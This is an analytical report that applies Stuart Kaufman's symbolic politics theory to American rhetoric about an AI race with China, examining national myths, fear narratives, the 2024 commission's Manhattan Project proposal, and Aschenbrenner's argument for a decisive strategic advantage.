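# Fear narratives and elite outbidding in the framing of a US-China AI race

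## What symbolic politics theory says and how it applies to a technology rivalry

The United States and China lead the world in developing artificial intelligence. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, quoted by Lawfare, opens by saying that America "is in a race to achieve global dominance" in the technology. According to Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, belief in a decisive lead has helped drive hundreds of billions of dollars of investment and strict export controls (legal limits on sales abroad, here mainly of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China), even as the gap between the two countries' best models shrank from an estimated 12–14 months to two or three.

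Stuart Kaufman, a political scientist at the University of Delaware, developed symbolic politics theory to explain why groups go to war, in a study of four wars that accompanied the break-up of the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia. He argues that hostile myths, fear for the group's survival and leaders who exploit both reinforce one another until policies of domination become popular. The theory offers one explanation for the strong appeal of the race frame, which presents AI development as a contest between the United States and China that one side wins and the other loses. Washington now treats AI as a contest with "a single finish line and a single victor", according to Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race*. Kaufman built the theory for ethnic wars and later extended it to wars between states. Applying it to a technology is a further extension, which he does not appear to have made.

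### How people choose

Rational choice theory, the main rival to Kaufman's approach, assumes that people have stable, ordered preferences and choose whatever serves them best. Kaufman (2001), in *Modern Hatreds*, doubts both assumptions. People find it stressful to trade off values that can't be measured on the same scale, so they often avoid doing so, and their opinions then shift with the wording of the question. Polls in 1966 found majorities of Americans supporting President Johnson's Vietnam policy, which was to escalate the war, and majorities supporting de-escalation. Kaufman also argues that emotion moves people to act more than calculation does. He cites political scientist Donald Kinder's finding that Americans who were angrier at Saddam Hussein during the Gulf War had fewer qualms about civilian casualties and more enthusiasm for marching on Baghdad.

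Kaufman's core assumption, that "people choose by responding to the most emotionally potent symbol evoked", comes from Murray Edelman, who originated the symbolic approach to politics. A symbol in this sense refers to both an interest and a myth. A myth is a story, true or false, that gives events their meaning, usually by naming heroes and enemies. People who hold a myth tend to ignore or reject facts that contradict it. When a politician finds the right symbol, the audience therefore doesn't have to weigh one goal against another, because fear or anger has already put one of them first.

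The psychology behind symbolic politics theory gives good support to the claim that emotion changes people's priorities, but less to the stronger claim that the most potent symbol wins. Kaufman seldom had opinion polls from the wars he studied, so he inferred what followers wanted from what politicians and newspapers were saying. He reasoned that since people did mobilize, these were presumably the themes that moved them, which comes close to assuming what he was trying to show. He partly concedes this, and leaves the decisive evidence to future surveys and to experiments on how people react to ethnic symbols.

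### Three preconditions and three processes

War first requires a mythology that justifies hostility. Kaufman (2006), in *Symbolic Politics or Rational Choice*, counts a myth as hostile if it explicitly identifies the other group as an enemy, inferior, or both. French and German textbooks portrayed the neighbouring country as a hereditary enemy before the Second World War but no longer did so after the 1950s. The myth has to exist before a politician can exploit it, and usually someone else has spread it. The linguist Vuk Karadžić popularized the Serbian legends about Kosovo in the nineteenth century, and Slobodan Milošević, who led Serbia in the 1990s, used them but was also constrained by them. Kaufman therefore looked for myths in history texts written before each conflict began. This was sensible, since an analyst who starts with wartime speeches may mistake propaganda for the older myths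 that made it possible.

Members of the group must also fear for its existence. The danger can be genocide or the loss of an identity, and leaders often exaggerate it. Kaufman is concerned with the gut reaction that "our group is in danger", regardless of what a sober comparison of populations or armies would show. The last precondition is political opportunity. People need enough room to organize without effective repression, and ethnic rebels also need a territory to organize from. All three preconditions come in degrees, so strong myths can make up for limited opportunity, and vice versa.

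Given the preconditions, three processes drive the escalation. The first is mass hostility, which Kaufman measures by the popularity of policies aimed at dominating the other group. The second is what he calls chauvinist mobilization, in which leaders use symbols and organizations to turn hostile attitudes into support for such policies. The third is a security dilemma, in which steps one side takes for its own safety make the other side less safe, so both escalate.

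Kaufman's security dilemma differs from the textbook one, in which neither side wants a fight and each arms because it cannot be sure of the other's intentions. In the ethnic wars he studied, the sides were openly hostile, and each defined its security as dominance over the same land. Better information would not have helped, because each side had understood the other correctly. The three processes reinforce one another and can start in any order, but if one is missing, for instance because leaders define their group's needs modestly and work with the other side, war need not follow.

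The loop can start in two ways. When it is mass-led, hostility and fear are already high, and a political opening or a shocking event releases them against the government's wishes. Kaufman's example is Mountainous Karabakh, a mostly Armenian region inside Soviet Azerbaijan. Mikhail Gorbachev's policy of openness encouraged Karabakh's Armenians to petition for a change of status, and in February 1988 rallies spread from there to Yerevan, the Armenian capital, where up to a million people turned out. Orators invoked Mount Ararat and the genocide of 1915. Officials urged caution and warned of the consequences of a confrontation, but this had no effect. By the end of the month, mobs in the Azerbaijani city of Sumgait had killed or injured hundreds of Armenians. Nationalists then replaced the incumbents, and the war that followed killed some 20,000 people.

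On the elite-led route, which Kaufman considers the more common, people already in office stir up the public. Milošević used the media and the memory of Kosovo Field, a battle the Serbs lost to the Ottomans in 1389, to cast the Albanians of Kosovo as the old Turkish enemy and to justify Serbian rule over them, although the Albanians had never dominated Serbia. To tell the two routes apart, Kaufman checks how incumbent officials and the official media behaved while the mobilization was growing. If they resisted, the masses led; if they helped from the beginning, the elite probably did.

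### The test on Sudan and Rwanda

Kaufman says in *Modern Hatreds* that the book developed the theory without really testing it, because nearly all its cases ended in war. He meant the 2006 article to test it. In that article, he broke the theory into six propositions, one for each precondition and process, and compared them with two rationalist models on cases that rationalists claimed to explain.

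The first of these models, which he calls pure uncertainty, comes from David Lake and Donald Rothchild. In it, all leaders would prefer bargaining to war, but they fail to reach a bargain because they misjudge each other's hostility or strength, because neither can credibly promise to keep a deal, or because striking first brings an advantage. The other, elite predation, comes from Rui de Figueiredo and Barry Weingast. In this model, leaders who fear losing power provoke violence to change the political agenda. The public would rather have peace, but it cannot tell who began the violence, so it rationally backs its own side.

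In Sudan, President Jaafar al-Nimeiri signed a peace agreement with the largely Christian and animist south in 1972 and broke it in 1983, restarting a war in which some 2 million people died. Kaufman finds that southerners had little uncertainty about what Nimeiri wanted, because he had spent two years trying to break up the autonomous southern region and even longer moving toward Islamic law. Kaufman also doubts that the war was a shrewd way to keep power, since Nimeiri dropped the southern allies who had saved him during a 1976 coup attempt and brought in Islamist rivals who eventually replaced him. He did gain a popular cause. Northerners feared for their Arab and Muslim identity more than for their safety, and when Sudan held free elections in 1986, three parties making Islamist or sectarian appeals won 83 percent of the seats.

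Rwanda was the easier case for every model because all the suspected causes were present. The Tutsi-led rebel army had shown its superiority in February 1993, when it came within 23 kilometres of the capital. The following year Hutu extremists seized the government and sent the army's most reliable units to murder Tutsi civilians, more than half a million of whom were killed. That left weaker units to face the rebels, who won the war and took the country. The extremists' radio station announced the killing openly, which makes it unlikely that the public was deceived about who was attacking whom.

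Kaufman concludes that the uncertainty model fails in both cases, and that de Figueiredo and Weingast are right about predatory leaders but wrong about how those leaders win support. He also credits the rationalists with the insight that economic downturns, which discredited both regimes, explain much of the timing.

The verdict is more one-sided than the evidence supports. Kaufman was testing his own theory on two wars and no peaceful case, relying mainly on the judgments of English-speaking area specialists, and he himself advises caution. The Sudanese argument also has a weakness. Kaufman writes in the article's abstract that hostile policies became so popular that leaders "had little choice but to embrace them", but a leader who embraces what his public already wants is behaving much as a rationalist would expect. Nimeiri lost office because of the gamble, but that shows, at least in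 part, only that he misjudged it. The case does support a narrower but still useful claim, that a leader's incentives depend on which policies are popular and that myths help determine which ones are.

### Is hostile talk too common to explain anything?

The two cases came from *Violence and the Social Construction of Ethnic Identity*, a review by the political scientists James Fearon and David Laitin (2000) of books on ethnic conflict, including Francis Deng's on Sudan and Gérard Prunier's on Rwanda. Fearon and Laitin distinguished explanations in which individuals build ethnic identities for strategic reasons from those in which a culture's discourse builds them. In their abstract, they report considerable evidence for the strategic kind. Many peoples tell hostile stories about their neighbours without attacking them. In a passage that Kaufman quotes, Fearon and Laitin argue that discourse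 creates at best a disposition to violence and "is too widespread to explain variation in levels of violence across cases".

Kaufman agrees that hostile myths are common and ethnic wars rare. In his theory, a hostile myth is a precondition for war but leads to it only where there is also fear, opportunity and mobilization. He also denies that the myths are all alike. Northern Sudanese discourse ranked southerners as slaves, while Hutu propaganda called Tutsi cockroaches to be exterminated, and the violence differed accordingly. Southern Sudanese refugees found shelter in Khartoum, the northern capital, during the war. Kaufman calls the rationalists' reading of Deng bizarre, since Deng sums up southern identity in the word "resistance".

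The first half of the reply is sound, but it concedes part of the objection, because nobody can predict where war will break out from a factor that is present nearly everywhere alone. The second half is the better answer, but it requires measurements showing that stories differ and that conduct differs with them. Anyone who applies the theory to AI needs the same evidence. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes two senators at a hearing in May 2025, the Republican Ted Cruz saying that "America has to beat China in the AI race" and the Democrat Maria Cantwell that "we want to win against China". If nearly everyone in Washington talks like this, the talk cannot explain why one bill passes and another fails.

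### From ethnic groups to states

The latest version of the theory is the most relevant to AI. In *War as symbolic politics*, Kaufman (2019) extends it to international as well as civil war and shifts the emphasis from myths to symbolic predispositions, which are lasting biases, such as ideologies or prejudices, that shape how people react to political symbols. Kaufman argues that people think intuitively and that feeling more threatened makes them more aggressive in attitude and behaviour. Because attitudes alone don't start wars, he also draws on social movement research to explain which attitudes lead to collective action, looking at how people are organized and how leaders frame the issue.

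In this theory, the important causes of war are aggressive predispositions among leaders or the public, heightened threat perception, and strong political organizations behind aggressive leaders. Crises and long-running rivalries make war more likely by strengthening the first two. Cooperative ties across borders and democratic institutions are among the factors that promote peace. Banta and Kaufman (2022), in *Integrative pluralism and security studies*, add that the theory can be modified to explain how states choose between conflict and cooperation, so it could also apply to disputes that stop short of war.

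The two peace factors are only partly present between the United States and China. The countries have scientific and commercial ties, but export controls deliberately cut some of them. Only the United States is a democracy, and its elections are also where elite outbidding happens, as politicians compete to take a tougher line than their rivals to avoid looking weak.

### What to look for in the AI rivalry

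No published study appears to have applied Kaufman's theory to the AI race. The closest work on myth is *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a thematic analysis of the Senate's AI oversight hearings of 2023 and 2024. It identifies an "AI nationalism" that ties the technology to innovation, business, democracy and an open society, and argues that this closes off criticism. The analysis is evidence of what people said in the hearings, but it does not establish whether their words changed anyone's vote.

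The left-hand column of the table below paraphrases the six propositions from Kaufman's 2006 article. The other two columns are this report's extrapolation to AI.

| Kaufman's proposition | What would support it in the AI case | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| S1. Widespread myths on both sides justify hostility or a need to dominate | Stories older than the AI boom, in schoolbooks, speeches or party documents, cast the other country as an enemy or an inferior and claim a right to lead | The hostile stories first appear in recent lobbying material, or have no audience outside it |
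| S2. Fear of extinction is strong on both sides | Officials and voters describe second place as the end of freedom, sovereignty or a way of life | They describe it as lost sales, jobs or prestige, or the fear exists in one country only |
| S3. Both sides have a territorial base and the opportunity to mobilize | Both states have the money, firms, chips and political room for a build-up | One of them lacks the means to compete |
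| S4. Hostility is widespread, in the media and in popular support for domination or for resistance to it | Majorities want to keep the rival behind even at a cost to themselves | The public is indifferent, or prefers joint limits when a survey offers them |
| S5. Leaders use symbolic appeals to myth and fear to mobilize support | Leaders link AI to past victories or humiliations and gain votes, money or office by it | Appeals to wages and prices work as well, or tough talk earns nothing |
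| S6. Growing extremism among one side's leaders radicalizes the other's | Each government's stated aim of leadership strengthens the hardliners across the Pacific | Both governments mainly cite uncertainty, and accept limits once they can verify them |

Finding all six signs would still not be enough, because Kaufman also requires evidence that the preconditions helped cause the outcome. Researchers usually look for this evidence by tracing the order of events. In the AI case, that means checking whether an appeal came before the shift in opinion or policy it supposedly produced, and whether politicians who didn't use the appeal did any worse.

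The first two propositions are more doubtful for China than for the United States. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes an argument that the stronger forms of the race story circulate almost exclusively in the West, and that the real race to AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work) is among mostly American companies. If that is right, the 2006 version of the theory fits badly, since it requires hostile myths and existential fear on both sides. Kaufman's 2001 version is easier to satisfy because it requires at least one group whose myths justify dominance and another that holds together in opposition to it. A China that mainly wants to resist American dominance would fit the 2001 version but not the 2006 one.

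Evidence of fear on the American side is easy to find but hard to interpret. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes an essay against AI safety regulation in which the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance". This is a fear narrative, an account that presents a rival's gain as a danger to the nation's survival, freedom or way of life. It may also be correct, or partly so. Both justified and unjustified fear would satisfy Kaufman's second proposition, so strong fear in Washington would not by itself favour his theory over the plain explanation that China is dangerous.

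The theory does not require speakers to be cynical. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that some promoters of the race story probably believe it, while others may be inflating the danger on purpose. Stressing a threat that one sincerely believes to be large is threat emphasis, and knowingly exaggerating it to persuade people is threat inflation. Kaufman allows for both zealots and opportunists, and he thinks the extremists in Rwanda ended up believing their own propaganda.

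The sixth proposition best distinguishes Kaufman's security dilemma from an ordinary one, because he has said what would refute it. He wrote in 2001 that if he were wrong, leaders would justify their preparations by arguing that "we must be prepared because we do not know what they will do", and would be willing to compromise to avoid the conflict. An American or Chinese official who speaks of unknown intentions and asks for inspections is describing an ordinary security dilemma, whereas one who says that only supremacy is safe is describing Kaufman's. Officials surely make both kinds of statement, so the useful evidence is which kind accompanies the decisions governments actually make.

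His two routes, mass-led and elite-led, are harder to match to the AI race. The White House has proclaimed the race, which by his indicator points to the elite-led route. But technology executives were making the case years earlier, according to Transformer, and private companies hardly appear as independent mobilizers in the 2001 and 2006 versions of the theory. They fit better in the 2019 version, among the organizations that support aggressive leaders. Outbidding is also an awkward fit, because in *Modern Hatreds* leaders compete to be the truest nationalist mainly in mass-led conflicts, where an aroused public rewards them. If American politicians compete to be toughest while voters care little about AI, something other than popular passion must be rewarding them.

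Territory and bloodshed are the hardest parts of the theory to apply to an AI race. Kaufman's security dilemma rests on rival claims to something both sides cannot have, such as Karabakh, which cannot belong to two states. Only one country can lead in AI, but the country in second place keeps its models, its factories and its borders. Whether people treat rank itself as worth a sacrifice is partly a question for psychology. *Modern Hatreds* draws on experiments by Henri Tajfel in which people gave up gains for their own group to widen the gap with another, even when the experimenters had formed the groups at random. Support for export controls that cost American firms sales would fit this pattern, but it would fit equally well with a belief that the chips would end up in Chinese weapons. A survey would have to separate the two motives.

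Violence also helps drive Kaufman's loop. The first killings confirm the myths, discredit the moderates and become symbols themselves. The AI rivalry has produced no such killings, so weaker events must feed its loop, such as a rival's new model or new sanctions. Here the theory can be used to explain the escalation of policy in spending, trade restrictions and the removal of safety rules, but not the outbreak of a war.

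## National myths in American talk of an AI race

Kaufman looks for hostile myths in stories that people told before a conflict began. When American officials talk about AI, they mostly borrow from four such stories: American leadership of the free world, the shock of Sputnik, the Apollo moon landings, and the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. All four are much older than the AI boom. But the enemy in them was Nazi Germany or the Soviet Union, so a speaker who uses one has to put China in that enemy's place.

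### Four borrowed stories

Believers in American primacy hold that the United States ought to be first and that other countries' freedom depends on it. President Trump appealed to this belief in *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), a November 2025 executive order on AI for scientific research whose stated aims include "America's technological dominance and global strategic leadership". In June 2026 the Senate Banking Committee held a hearing with "American Dominance" in its title. At that hearing, Feith (2026), a former National Security Council official, testified in *AI and the American Dream* that export controls were important to preserving the country's advantages.

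Americans might benefit from better AI in China by buying it or learning from it. A belief in primacy makes it seem like bad news, because what matters is rank and even parity counts as a loss. Speaking at the Hudson Institute, a conservative Washington think tank, Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, scorned parity and asked for "superiority to China and everybody else" (transcript, *Securing America’s AI Advantage*, 2026). "Everybody else" includes Britain and Japan, so at least part of this wish to be first has nothing to do with hostility to China.

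The Soviet Union's launch of the Sputnik satellite in 1957 surprised Americans who had assumed they were ahead, and the usual moral is that a complacent country must wake up and spend. Trump told the same story without naming Sputnik when he called the Chinese AI system DeepSeek a "wake-up call" and urged Americans to stay "laser-focused" on winning, remarks quoted by Turkel in *AI, National Security, and the Global Technology Race*. Commentators in China have also used the symbol. According to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), they spoke of a "Sputnik moment" when Google's AlphaGo program beat the top Chinese player of the board game Go in May 2017. Two months later, the Chinese government published its plan to lead the world in AI by 2030.

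The Sputnik story makes reassuring evidence worthless, because someone who always assumes a hidden Chinese advance cannot learn from evidence that China is behind. Michael Kuiken, a member of the commission, told Axios (2025) that "we should assume that at any time we are going to be surprised" by China's progress, and that the United States shouldn't wait for its intelligence agencies to report it. He had some reason for this, since intelligence agencies do miss things and DeepSeek had just startled Washington.

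In the late 1950s, soon after Sputnik, leading American experts wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in intercontinental missiles. Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl recall this "missile gap" in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’*. A 1961 intelligence estimate put the Soviet total at four, against about forty American missiles. By then the United States had already begun a crash program, which Belfield and Ruhl blame for hastening a world in which a president has minutes to respond to a warning of attack. They call the Chinese Communist Party a real threat, but they want better intelligence before anyone starts another crash program.

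Comparing AI to Apollo gives the race a finish line, because everyone can see which country lands on the Moon first and the other can never take that place. The comparison also makes public spending on private companies look patriotic. Kuiken described both Apollo and the Manhattan Project as "contracts with industry", which is how he thought the government should pay for AGI.

AI has no obvious equivalent of the Moon. Will Roper, then in charge of buying technology for the US Air Force, wrote in WIRED in 2020 that "there is no moon in this digital 'space race'", though he still wanted the country to hurry. At the Hudson event, the two politicians on stage disagreed about whether the race would end. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, expected the winner of the race to superintelligence to "be apparent to everybody". Mast called it "an indefinite race", a phrase he credited to Jensen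 Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. The difference matters for policy because people may accept emergency spending or looser safety rules for a few years to reach a goal, but an indefinite race would make the emergency permanent.

The Manhattan Project analogy treats AI as a weapon. If the first country to get it can coerce the rest, then cost hardly matters and publishing research amounts to leaking it. Trump's Genesis order calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project", but its contents are milder. The Department of Energy is to combine federal datasets and supercomputers so that AI agents can test hypotheses in fields such as biotechnology and nuclear fusion. The order requires strict vetting of outside collaborators and compliance with classification rules, but it also asks officials to look for chances to work with foreign scientists, and it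 makes the effort depend on funding from Congress. Scientific American headlined its article *U.S. Launches Apollo-Style Mission to Harness AI and Big Data*, replacing the Manhattan Project with the Moon program. Americans watched the Moon landing on television but learned of the bomb only after it had destroyed Hiroshima, so the two analogies imply very different degrees of openness.

The history of the Manhattan Project also differs from the legend. Many of the scientists who pressed for an American bomb feared a German one, but Belfield and Ruhl point out that Hitler had decided against a crash program by June 1942. They think the scientists were right to act on what they knew that year. The project nevertheless cost 0.4 percent of American GDP in 1944 and produced secrets that the Soviet Union stole for its own bomb.

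### The commission's Manhattan Project for AGI

Congress created the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2000 to watch how trade with China affects American security. The bipartisan commission holds hearings and publishes a report of about 800 pages each year. On 19 November 2024, it sent its *2024 Report to Congress* to the leaders of both houses.

The commission's first recommendation was that Congress fund "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. It wanted Congress to authorize multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and to have the Pentagon give AI supplies a "DX rating". Under this rating, the policy writer Dean Ball explains in Hyperdimensional's *Questions, Unasked and Unanswered*, the government would have first claim on every chip, data centre or transformer it judged necessary, though it could not seize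 anything. Ball calls this close to government command of the resources involved.

The commission's evidence pointed mostly to an American lead. It found that the United States and its partners led in advanced chips, and that the United States led in computing power and AI models. It cited an estimate that Chinese firms were about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced logic chips, and judged that China was unlikely to catch up at scale in high-end AI chips on its own. Three American companies held 67 percent of the world cloud market, against roughly 8 percent for China's largest three. The commission did document serious Chinese ambitions, including state investment in semiconductors of more than $150 billion since 2014 and work on military uses of AI. But a government can have these ambitions without running a crash program for AGI. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told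 Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". Ball found that the report mentioned AGI only in the recommendation itself.

The commission treated the same kind of project differently when China ran it. The AI chapter presents Project 596, which gave China the atomic bomb in 1964, as an example of a techno-nationalism "often rooted in fear of being dominated" by technologically superior foreigners, although that description would fit the American proposal about as well.

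Ball objects mainly to the Manhattan Project analogy. AGI may turn out to resemble electricity or the computer, which armies depend on but nobody thinks of as a weapon, and a Manhattan Project for electricity would make little sense. He also asks who would run the program, whether the companies would have to merge, whether their many foreign employees could stay, and whether the military would ever release the result. He does not assume that America would win, since China can build power supplies quickly and could concentrate its chips in one place. Ball suspected that the recommendation was a trial balloon. Tong noted in a Reuters report, *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*, that the commission gave no specific investment strategy.

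The commissioners had a reason that did not depend on China being close. They argued that some technologies reward whoever develops them first so heavily that the winner shifts the balance of power. If AGI is one of them, a modest chance of losing might justify a large effort. But this argument requires estimates of the chance and the cost, and the recommendation included neither.

Axios also asked Kuiken about the danger of people losing control of AGI. He replied that he would take "American democracy over the Chinese government any day of the week", and added that there were risks to confront along the way. A system that escapes control is dangerous whoever built it, so comparing governments doesn't answer the question. Kaufman's theory predicts this kind of reply, because it holds that a strong symbol spares the speaker from weighing one danger against another. But this was one remark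 in an edited interview, and Kuiken may have had a fuller answer.

Congress does not appear to have created the proposed program. In November 2025 the commission's top recommendation was a new federal body for economic statecraft, according to ANI's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*. In ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report*, Kuiken and his colleague Leland Miller justified the new body on bureaucratic grounds, without appealing to a national myth. They said sanctions and export controls languish with mid-level officials in departments that have other priorities. Trump's Genesis order, issued the same month, used the Manhattan Project comparison for AI in science and did not mention AGI or the commission. The comparison has proved more popular than the program it was meant to promote, which counts against any simple claim that the most potent symbol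 wins policy debates.

### Old fears of Asia, or hostility to a government?

The stories of Sputnik, Apollo and the Manhattan Project feature a dangerous and usually very capable rival, but none of them portrays China as an enemy or an inferior, which is Kaufman's test for a hostile myth. The theory applies only if something else portrays China that way.

Kerry McInerney, who tracked coverage of the AI arms race for the AI Now Institute in 2022 and 2023, coined the term "Yellow Techno-Peril" for the return of older Western racial fears, now in talk about AI, that Asians would overrun or control the West. One of two patterns she finds in the American coverage is that commentators turn a contest between states into a clash of civilizations. Air Force general Richard Moore said in 2023 that Americans had "a moral compass" because their society was Judeo-Christian, and that "not everybody does".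 The journalist Craig Smith traced China's AI advantage to Confucius and wrote of the "docility" with which its citizens accept controls.

The other pattern is suspicion that people of Chinese descent act for the Chinese state. McInerney compares it with the American panic over Japanese industry in the 1980s. In 1982 two laid-off car workers in Detroit beat Vincent Chin, a Chinese American draftsman, to death, blaming him for lost jobs. Her recent example is the China Initiative, which the Justice Department began in 2018 to catch economic spies. MIT Technology Review found that 88 percent of the defendants were of Chinese heritage.

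McInerney's history is stronger than her evidence about AI. She gathered articles through daily news alerts and chose the pertinent ones for close reading, so she can show that racial language occurs but not how common it is. The 88 percent figure shows who bore the risk of mistakes, but it is hard to interpret because a program aimed at Chinese espionage would probably charge many people with ties to China even if prosecutors were scrupulous.

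American politicians usually say their quarrel is with the Communist Party. At a June 2025 hearing, a lawmaker who had introduced a bill to track advanced chips warned that "the CCP will seize another critical technology" and described a weapon for "authoritarian control" (U.S. Congress, 2025). Evidence can support or refute such complaints about conduct. McInerney herself accepts criticism of the party's authoritarianism and its violence against the Uyghurs.

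Politicians often blur the distinction between the Chinese state and Chinese people, even in one person's remarks. In comments published in March, Senator Jim Banks said that the PRC would "lie, steal, and cheat", and in the same week he warned against letting "the Chinese" win (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026). At the Hudson event he moved from the Chinese Communist Party's record on American campuses to the Chinese nationals who work as engineers at AI companies. Espionage by insiders is a reasonable worry, but this step extends suspicion from a government to anyone who holds its passport. Loose wording doesn't prove racial motives, but it lets an audience hear a warning about either the state or the people.

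### Superhero and supervillain

The Hudson event also produced the year's most openly mythical language. Mast compared AI to the spider that bit Peter Parker, which could create either a hero or a villain, and then said that "America is the superhero in this fight, and China is the supervillain". Banks, who had already called the contest "a moral race", did not object to the comparison. On 26 June 2026 the South China Morning Post covered the event in *US ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest* (Quaggin, 2026). The headline credited the words to "American officials", but the transcript shows that only Mast used them. The Office of Senator Jim Banks reposted the article with that headline. Quaggin also quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had said two days earlier that the biggest risk in AI was China getting ahead.

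By Kaufman's measure, Mast plainly named China as an enemy. It is less clear that he cast China as inferior, since a supervillain is wicked but at least as strong as the hero. Later in the conversation, Mast said that the Chinese were "constantly having to copy the United States" and that Americans had the advantage in creativity. He thus portrayed China as both a formidable enemy and a lesser inventor. McInerney describes the same double image in older Western writing, which portrayed Asia as both too technological and not technological enough. However, the belief that Chinese firms copy is also a claim about industrial espionage, and may be partly true.

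Mast's remark is only weak evidence of a national myth, because he was improvising and wasn't sure at first which comic-book company owned his characters. The treatment of China in American schoolbooks would be better evidence.

### Stories that pull the other way

American history also offers symbols for restraint, such as scientific openness. Scientists of Chinese descent who objected to the China Initiative argued that openness and international collaboration had made the United States a leader. Belfield and Ruhl give a figure that supports them: more than 85 percent of Chinese PhD students in the United States intend to stay after graduating, and do. This is still an appeal to American leadership, but it supports admitting Chinese scientists, while the Manhattan Project story supports keeping them out.

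The other national myth is arms control with Moscow. Senator Bernie Sanders held an event at the Capitol in 2026 with panelists from China, and cited Ronald Reagan's negotiations with Mikhail Gorbachev as a precedent for cooperation on AI. When the Hudson moderator raised this, Banks answered that "Reagan had the upper hand" and that Congress should use export controls to give Trump the upper hand too. A commentary in Fox News' *China approves world’s first commercial brain chip* presents Reagan chiefly as a president who denied Western technology to the Soviet Union. Reagan both negotiated and restricted technology, so supporters of either policy can cite him.

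Bessent applied Banks's reasoning to the planned AI talks between Washington and Beijing, saying that China was willing to talk only "because we are ahead". Even on this reading, the Reagan story allows for an agreement once America is strong enough, while Mast's indefinite race rules one out because no lead would ever be large enough for America to stop racing.

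## How losing the lead became a threat to national survival

Mast's indefinite race makes sense only if coming second would be unbearable. Kaufman's theory also depends on fear that strong, because people behave differently when they expect to lose their country than when they expect to lose sales or prestige. American warnings about AI became this dire fairly recently. In 2021 a government commission worried that the country might lose its technological lead. By 2025 Vice President JD Vance was saying that if America paused AI development to work on safety, Americans might end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." (quoted in Arbel and Tokson, *The AI Race Isn't Real*, 2026).

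Four claims connect losing the lead in AI to a threat to national survival: China is advancing in AI; AI decides how powerful a country is; the first country to reach AGI will keep its advantage permanently; and whoever comes second will therefore have to live on the winner's terms. Writers have argued carefully for some of these claims and assumed others.

### The 2021 commission

Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in a defence act for fiscal year 2019. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chair. According to TWZ's *U.S. 'Not Prepared To Defend Or Compete' With China On AI*, the commission issued its 756-page report on 1 March 2021.

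The executive summary of NSCAI's *Final Report* describes American technological predominance as under threat for the first time since the Second World War. The commissioners wrote that China had "the might, talent, and ambition" to take the lead in AI within a decade if trends did not change. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work called China "an AI peer in many areas" and the leader in some applications.

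The commissioners also gave reasons to think that AI determines which countries hold power. They argued that a machine that perceives, evaluates and acts faster than a person is an advantage in any field, and that human operators could not keep up with drone swarms or AI-driven cyberattacks. These are persuasive reasons to have good military AI, but a country can defend itself against drone swarms without leading the world in AI.

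Only one sentence in the summary covers the claim that the leader stays ahead. In it, the commissioners wrote that they "know" advances in AI build on themselves and "confer significant first-mover advantages". They did not estimate there how large those advantages are or how long they last, and they did not describe second place as subjection. Schmidt and Work called China's domestic use of AI "a chilling precedent" for anyone who values liberty. The commission still wanted Washington to discuss AI and crisis stability with its competitors, and to ask Russia and China to promise that only humans would authorize the use of nuclear weapons. It also wrote that the race for AI supremacy "is not like the space race to the moon".

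### Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*

Leopold Aschenbrenner had worked at OpenAI on how to control superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He published a book-length manuscript, *Situational Awareness*, in June 2024. In its chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he argued for the two claims the commission had left undeveloped, and wrote that in the race to AGI "the free world's very survival will be at stake".

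Aschenbrenner's model for a decisive lead is the Gulf War of 1991. The American-led coalition, whose technology he puts 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's, destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. It killed 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis and lost 292 of its own troops. He then supposes that superintelligence would compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At ten times the normal speed, a country two or three years ahead in superintelligence would be 20 to 30 years ahead in weapons. He thinks it could even find and destroy the submarines and mobile launchers that carry a rival's nuclear deterrent. If AI systems improved themselves quickly enough, a lead of a few months might be decisive.

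The whole argument depends on how much AI would speed up scientific progress. Aschenbrenner concedes that nobody knows the limits of science or how much friction would slow it down. At his tenfold speed, a three-month lead would be worth only two and a half years of ordinary progress, so his claim that a lead of months could be decisive needs a second, much stronger assumption. The Gulf War is also an odd model for subjection, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons and Saddam Hussein still governed it for twelve years after his defeat.

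Strategists use the term "decisive strategic advantage" for the position Aschenbrenner describes. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* defines it as a superiority large enough for one actor to dominate the rest of the world militarily and economically. According to the paper, believers expect AI systems to take over AI research, so that progress compounds and any gap between the leader and the others grows. The leader would use its AI to design new weapons and defences and to run factories that mass-produce them. Eventually it could disarm its rivals easily, and then stop their AI programmes by threat or force. All this assumes that the people who build a superintelligence can keep it under control.

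Aschenbrenner bases his claim that second place means subjection on the character of the Chinese government. A dictator whose soldiers and police were obedient machines would not have to fear a coup or uprising, so his rule might never end. Aschenbrenner points to the camps that held a million Uyghurs, the crushing of a free Hong Kong and the surveillance of ordinary citizens. These are serious evidence of how the party treats people under its rule, but weaker evidence of what it would do to a defeated America, and he admits, "I genuinely do not know the intentions of the CCP".

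Kaufman would count such an admission as a sign of an ordinary security dilemma, in which promises and inspections can help. Aschenbrenner nevertheless calls the hope of a safety treaty "fanciful", because either side could break the treaty quickly and would gain too much by doing so. This is the problem of credible promises from Lake and Rothchild's rationalist model, so the most alarming text in the debate fits this rival theory at least as well as Kaufman's.

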